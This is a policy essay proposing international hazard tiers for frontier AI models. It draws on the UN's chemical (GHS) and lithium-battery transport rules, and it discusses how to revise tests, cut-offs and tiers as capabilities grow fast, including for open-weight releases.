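Shared test data with national tiers would be easier to negotiate, because a government that accepts another's data gives up no control over its own decisions. The system could also grow gradually, as the OECD's did. OECD members started cooperating on chemicals in 1971, made the acceptance of data binding in 1981 and opened the system to non-members in 1997. AI institutes would have to move faster, but they could also begin with a few willing countries and a few reliable tests. One model could still have different tiers in different countries, which is the confusion that the GHS was supposed to end. Fixed cut-offs under the building-block approach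 would prevent most of this, because each country would assign its own tiers from the same data and with the same boundaries.

Buyers could act soonest. Starting next month, a government department, bank or cloud company could buy only frontier models that have a standard hazard sheet and have been tested by an approved laboratory. Some of the strongest pressure to adopt the GHS came from trade, and World Trade Organization rules already encourage countries to base their product regulations on international standards where they exist. But those rules were written for goods, and it is unclear how far they would apply to a hosted model or a free download. Buyers also care mainly about their own safety. A bank that checks whether a model will leak its customers' data still has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help somebody make a virus.

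Institutes that already work together could start by accepting each other's results on a few tests of hacking ability, and governments could require those results when they buy AI. That would create a market for the tests and show which laboratories deserve trust. A treaty would be worth negotiating mainly for the top tier, where one country's decision to allow a model's publication could put all the others at risk. The negotiations would be much more likely to succeed if both sides' laboratories had already been getting the same results on the same models for a few years.

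## Keeping the classes up to date as models change

Laboratories in two countries could assign a model the same tier and both be wrong because their test was too old for the latest models. The UN revises its two chemical systems every two years. That is frequent enough for acetone, whose flammability doesn't change, but it has been much too slow for lithium batteries.

### From a proposal to a binding rule

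A change starts with a paper from a government or an organisation with observer status, such as an industry association. The sub-committees meet twice a year, in the summer and around December. At the end of each two-year cycle, the parent committee adopts what the sub-committees have agreed.

| Step | Transport rules, 23rd edition | GHS, 11th edition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts discuss proposals | 2021 and 2022 | 2023 and 2024 |
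| The committee adopts the changes | December 2022 | December 2024 |
| The UN publishes the new edition | 2023 | September 2025 |
| The changes become binding | January 2025 for air, road and rail, January 2026 for all ships | When each country amends its own law |

A proposal from the summer of 2021 could therefore take four and a half years to bind every ship. Publication can also be late. García Couto (2025), in *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*, expected the 11th edition of the GHS by June 2025. It came out on 12 September, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*.

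Small changes can pass at the first attempt. In July 2026 the transport experts agreed to China's request to drop the word "synthetic" from the entry for camphor, so that it would also cover natural camphor. A dispute about thermite, a metal mixture that burns extremely hot, has been harder to settle. Many tests suggest that thermite is not an explosive, but Germany objected that some of them departed from the standard methods and that the data were incomplete. Myndigheten för civilt försvar's *Rapport från det 68:e mötet med FN:s subkommitté TDG* (2026), a Swedish government agency's account of the meeting, reports that Germany wanted to keep the existing rules until there was better evidence.

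Revision 11 of the GHS made three changes that are relevant to AI:

- It widened the class for chemicals that damage the ozone layer and added a category for those that contribute to global warming. The hazard was hardly new, since governments had agreed to limit some of these gases in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997.
- It added guidance on identifying chemicals that cause skin allergies without testing them on animals. The class stayed the same and only the evidence changed.
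- It added guidance on gases such as nitrogen and helium, which can suffocate people by displacing oxygen. They did not get a new class, but authorities may require the warning "May displace oxygen and be fatal".

An AI scheme could use the last approach for manipulation, which is too poorly understood for countries to agree on tiers. They could agree on a standard warning first and add a class later if the tests improve.

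### Lithium batteries

The UN's early entries for lithium batteries did not distinguish lithium-metal batteries, which are common in watches and cameras and usually not rechargeable, from the rechargeable lithium-ion batteries in phones and electric cars. UN 3090 covered lithium batteries shipped on their own, and UN 3091 covered those contained in equipment or packed with it. Small batteries were exempt from most of the rules.

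In April 1999 two pallets of exempt lithium-metal batteries caught fire at Los Angeles airport after handlers had unloaded them from a passenger flight. The American government later found in tests that halon, the gas used to put out fires in aircraft holds, did not work on burning lithium metal. In December 2004 the United States banned cargo shipments of these batteries on passenger aircraft.

The UN gave lithium-ion batteries their own numbers, UN 3480 and UN 3481, in the 2007 edition of its dangerous goods recommendations, and the transport codes adopted them in 2009. In September 2010 a UPS cargo plane carrying more than 81,000 lithium batteries caught fire and crashed in Dubai, killing both pilots. Investigators found that shippers had failed to declare at least three consignments of batteries as dangerous goods. In July 2011 an Asiana cargo plane carrying lithium-ion batteries and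 flammable liquids crashed off South Korea after a fire, killing both pilots. Investigators could not establish what started the fire.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) banned lithium-metal batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft from January 2015. In February 2016 its council extended the ban to lithium-ion batteries, effective 1 April, less than six weeks later. It also limited lithium-ion batteries carried on cargo aircraft to a 30% charge. The batteries kept their class and UN numbers throughout, so the council could act without waiting for a new classification.

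The classification was still too broad. UN 3480 covers both a phone battery and a car battery weighing half a tonne, although some designs burn fiercely when a cell fails and others hardly burn at all. The UN's transport experts therefore asked a working group to find a way to classify batteries by hazard and then set transport conditions for each category. ICAO hosted the working group's first meeting in March 2017. HCB Magazine (2022) wrote that the project could end the constant rewriting of battery rules.

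The group presented its first complete set of draft rules in July 2026. Existing tests check that a battery can withstand the normal stresses of a journey. The new tests would measure what happens when a cell goes into thermal runaway, a reaction that produces heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Testers would record whether the reaction spreads to other cells, how much heat and flammable gas it gives off, and how much the battery's charge affects it. According to Americase International's *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026), each battery would then go into one of five categories based on its results, from A to E, with E for those that pose little or no danger in transport.

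Delegates broadly supported the plan but did not adopt it. One dispute was about how many new UN numbers it needs beyond the four in the draft. Myndigheten för civilt försvar reports concern that having only four would put too many details into special provisions. Americase International reports that the working group agreed on 10 to 12 and that some delegates want more. A further version was due at the session that began on 23 November 2026. If the committee adopted the plan in this cycle, the transport codes would normally include it from January 2029. Under one suggestion, the old system would run alongside it until at least 2032, about 16 years after the work began.

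Cost is another obstacle. The industry group MDTC estimates that the tests would cost $25,000 to $35,000 per battery design, and many companies have hundreds of designs. At $30,000 each, a company with 200 designs would pay $6 million. MDTC wants simpler rules for the safest batteries first.

In the meantime, the committee keeps adjusting the old rules. Lithium-ion cells of up to 20 watt-hours are exempt from most requirements, a limit that dates from 2006. China proposed raising the limit to 40 watt-hours, citing tests in which cells of 2 to 50 watt-hours behaved similarly. Delegates replied that safety, not market needs, should determine the limit, and asked for more data. At the same session, according to Americase International, they set a limit of 50 watt-hours for single-cell batteries, which are cells fitted with parts such as a case and terminals. Both decisions may be defensible,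 but the difference is hard to explain to the people who pack the batteries.

Another weakness of the exemption is that a shipper can fill a container with thousands of small batteries, each of them exempt, without putting any warning on the outside. IMO's *Batteries* (2026), a paper that Germany, Singapore and others submitted to the UN's shipping agency, calls this a "significant safety gap". Schuler's *World Shipping Council Calls for IMO Action* (2026) reports that the council, which represents shipping lines, has asked governments to close this gap.

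Countries that can't wait make their own rules, as China did in late 2026 when it announced rail trials that sort batteries partly by chemistry and charge. According to *四部门：加快提升锂电池铁路运输服务保障能力* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site 千龙网, approved manufacturers can ship lithium iron phosphate batteries in ordinary containers. They can also ship nickel-based batteries this way if the charge is no more than 30%. Other batteries need special fire-resistant containers. These rules are sensible for a trial, but they could be hard to reconcile with a UN system based on how each design behaves.

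### How quickly AI models change

Batteries have improved a great deal since 1999, but AI models improve much faster. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The tasks are largely software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over one two-year UN cycle, that would be nearly seven doublings:

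2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an older rate of one doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the increase would have been about elevenfold.

The pace may also change within a cycle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An international committee might have to plan its revisions without such evidence.

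Tests become too easy at a similar pace. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). METR also had to build longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

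None of these figures measures dangerous capability. A model can solve research problems in mathematics without being able to help a novice grow a virus, and a model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer is not thereby a hundred times as dangerous. Task difficulty also does not rise steadily with length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

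The level of the time horizons is also less certain than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error in the level matters more to a classification scheme than the trend does, because a model's tier depends on which side of a cut-off it is on today.

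Progress has probably also been less even than the doubling time suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In METR's latest tests, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Since hacking results are easier to check than help with biology, a scheme's cyberattack tests will probably become outdated first. Britain's AI Security Institute has reported rapid progress on cyber tasks, which fits that guess.

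Suppose, for illustration, that Tier 2 for cyberattacks began with attacks that take an expert 8 hours and Tier 3 with attacks that take 80. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the best models would pass through Tier 2 in about a year. If a committee revised the rules every two years, models could enter and leave Tier 2 between revisions.

### What would need revising

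Most of these changes would not require the committee to rewrite the rules. If a chemist invents a stronger poison, it goes into Category 1 and the GHS stays as it is. A stronger model can likewise go into a higher tier without any change to the tier's definition.

| What has changed | What the scheme should do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is more capable | Give it a higher tier | Before release |
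| Ordinary tools have improved | Retest older models near a boundary | Within weeks |
| A test is too easy or its questions have leaked | Replace the test and keep the tier | Within months |
| Better evidence shows that a cut-off is in the wrong place | Change the cut-off | At the next two-year revision |
| A new kind of harm has appeared | Issue a standard warning, then consider a new class | A warning within months, a class at the next revision |

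The most useful rule would be to fix the classes and tiers in the international agreement and put the tests in a separate manual that technical staff can update. The UN already keeps its test manual separate from the GHS, although it revises both through the same committee. AI laboratories would need a faster process for updating the manual, perhaps every three months.

A saturated test can still be useful. If Tier 2 starts at 65% and a model scores 98%, the test shows that the model has reached at least Tier 2. It can't show whether the model has reached Tier 3, so that boundary needs its own, harder tasks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike the Celsius scale, no scale of AI capability has equal steps. A classification scheme doesn't need equal steps, because its tiers only have to be in the right order. The GHS cut-offs for poisons, for example, are unevenly spaced.

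To keep a new test from moving the boundary, laboratories could run the old and new versions on the same reference models. If models that scored about 65% on the old test score about 40% on the new one, 40% becomes the new cut-off. But if those models had seen the old questions in training, their 65% would overstate their ability. The new cut-off would then be too low, and weaker models would end up in Tier 2. Laboratories should therefore use reference models that finished training before the questions could have leaked.

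Cyberattack tests pose an extra difficulty because their targets change. A network that counted as well defended in 2026 may be an easy target by 2028, or typical networks may be much harder to attack because defenders are using AI. The hazard sheet should name the edition of the test, so readers can tell whether "ordinary company networks" means those of 2026 or 2028.

Numbering the tiers upwards would also make them easier to extend. The GHS has no room above Category 1 and has had to split it into 1A and 1B in some classes. If most frontier models reached Tier 3, an AI committee could add a Tier 4 without changing the meaning of the other three.

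### Provisional tiers and expiry dates

The UN Model Regulations have a rule for samples sent to a laboratory because their hazard is uncertain. The shipper assigns a tentative class based on what it knows, uses the most severe packing group possible and limits each package to 2.5 kilograms. A new model could get a provisional tier after a few days of tests, set at the highest level that the results can't rule out. The developer could offer it to a limited number of customers while the full tests continued. This would make the wait less of a burden and give the developer a reason to help the laboratory finish quickly.

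A full classification should expire too, although putting an expiry date on every model would take a lot of laboratory time. If the joint list has 40 models and each classification lasts six months, laboratories would have to run 80 tests a year. At four weeks per test, that is 320 laboratory-weeks, enough to keep six laboratories busy all year. Many of those tests would be wasted, because a model already in the top tier cannot move up and one far below a boundary is unlikely to cross it.

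Retesting only when something has changed would take less laboratory time. Every three months, laboratories could run a few reference models with the best widely available agent software. If the scores had risen by 10 points since the last full round, every model within 10 points of a higher tier would need a new test. If that applied to 10 of the 40 models and happened twice a year, the work would fall to 80 laboratory-weeks a year. Better tools might help some models more than the reference models, so it would still be useful for every classification to expire after a year or so.

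The developer of a closed model would also have to report further training, because the fingerprint of the model's weights would no longer match the one on the sheet. Under the inheritance rule, whether a derivative of an open-weight model had to be retested would depend on the kind of training.

When a model's tier expires, the old requirements should stay in force until a new test result replaces them. Otherwise, a developer could escape them by delaying the test. For a model in a low tier, the authority could also forbid wider release after the expiry date.

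### Emergency changes

ICAO's 2016 ban is a good precedent for an emergency change because it altered the duties without changing the classification. An AI authority could do the same if, for example, somebody published agent software that made ordinary models much better at attacking hospitals. It could require hosts to restrict the most affected models that week and leave the laboratories to decide their tiers.

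But temporary measures tend to last. ICAO intended its ban to apply until it had a standard for fire-resistant packaging, which it expected by 2018, and the ban was still in force in 2026. That may be right for aircraft. An emergency rule for AI should lapse after six months unless the full committee renews it, because the emergency may pass or turn out to be a false alarm.

A government could also misuse the power against a foreign competitor. Requiring authorities in at least three countries to agree would make this harder, as long as they had to publish their reasons. Each country could still act sooner within its own borders.

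### Baselines that rise with every release

A threshold set relative to free tools never needs updating, which is tempting in a fast-moving field, but it can drift a long way.

Suppose 10 in 100 biology graduates can complete a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, and a country lets developers publish a model's weights if the model raises that number by no more than 5 over the best free tool. If each release adds the full 5, the first raises the number to 15, the second to 20 and the sixth to 40. Every developer has followed the rule, but four times as many graduates can now do the work. A fixed cut-off of 10 above the 2021 number would have put the second release in the lower tier.

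The delegates who refused to raise the battery limit just because the market had changed were defending the same principle. However, a fixed number can be wrong from the start. If China's data are right, cells just above and just below 20 watt-hours are about equally dangerous, and the limit inconveniences manufacturers for little benefit. A fixed AI cut-off should therefore change when better evidence about harm emerges, but not just because more models have crossed it.

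Authorities could still take free tools into account when they set duties, as long as the tier stays the same.

### Reclassifying a model after its weights are public

Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, and unlike old stock of a reclassified chemical, the copies never run out. Suppose Saltmarsh published Heron 2 with a Tier 2 classification for cyberattacks, 50,000 people downloaded it, and six months later better agent software raised it to Tier 3. Even if hosts and cloud companies could remove 95% of the copies, 2,500 would remain, and anyone who had one could upload the model again.

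Reclassification would still be useful. Large hosting sites would take the file down, which would keep it from some of the novices it would help most. Cloud companies would know to restrict services that run it, and businesses using it could switch to another model or limit what it can access. Hospitals and power companies could treat the new tier as a warning to fix known weaknesses sooner. The authority could stop Saltmarsh from publishing a stronger successor. But none of this would do much against a skilled attacker who already had a copy.

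Before it approves a public release, the authority therefore has to consider what tier the model might reach later. If the cut-off is 65% and better tools typically add 10 points in a year, a model that scores 60% today is probably too close to the cut-off. The safety margin should also include what others could add by further training. The large gap between Moonshot's K3 and K3.1 Pro suggests that 10 points might be far too little, although few outsiders could afford as much training as Moonshot did.

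A waiting period would provide better evidence than a guess about the margin. The developer could offer the model as a hosted service for, say, six months, and publish the weights only if nobody found a way to push it into a higher tier. The developer could still withdraw the hosted model if testers found something worse than expected. Moonshot waited about two weeks between announcing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. A six-month delay would hurt a company whose model may be outdated by then, as well as researchers and small businesses that depend on open weights, so it should apply only to models near the tier at which the authority would refuse a release.
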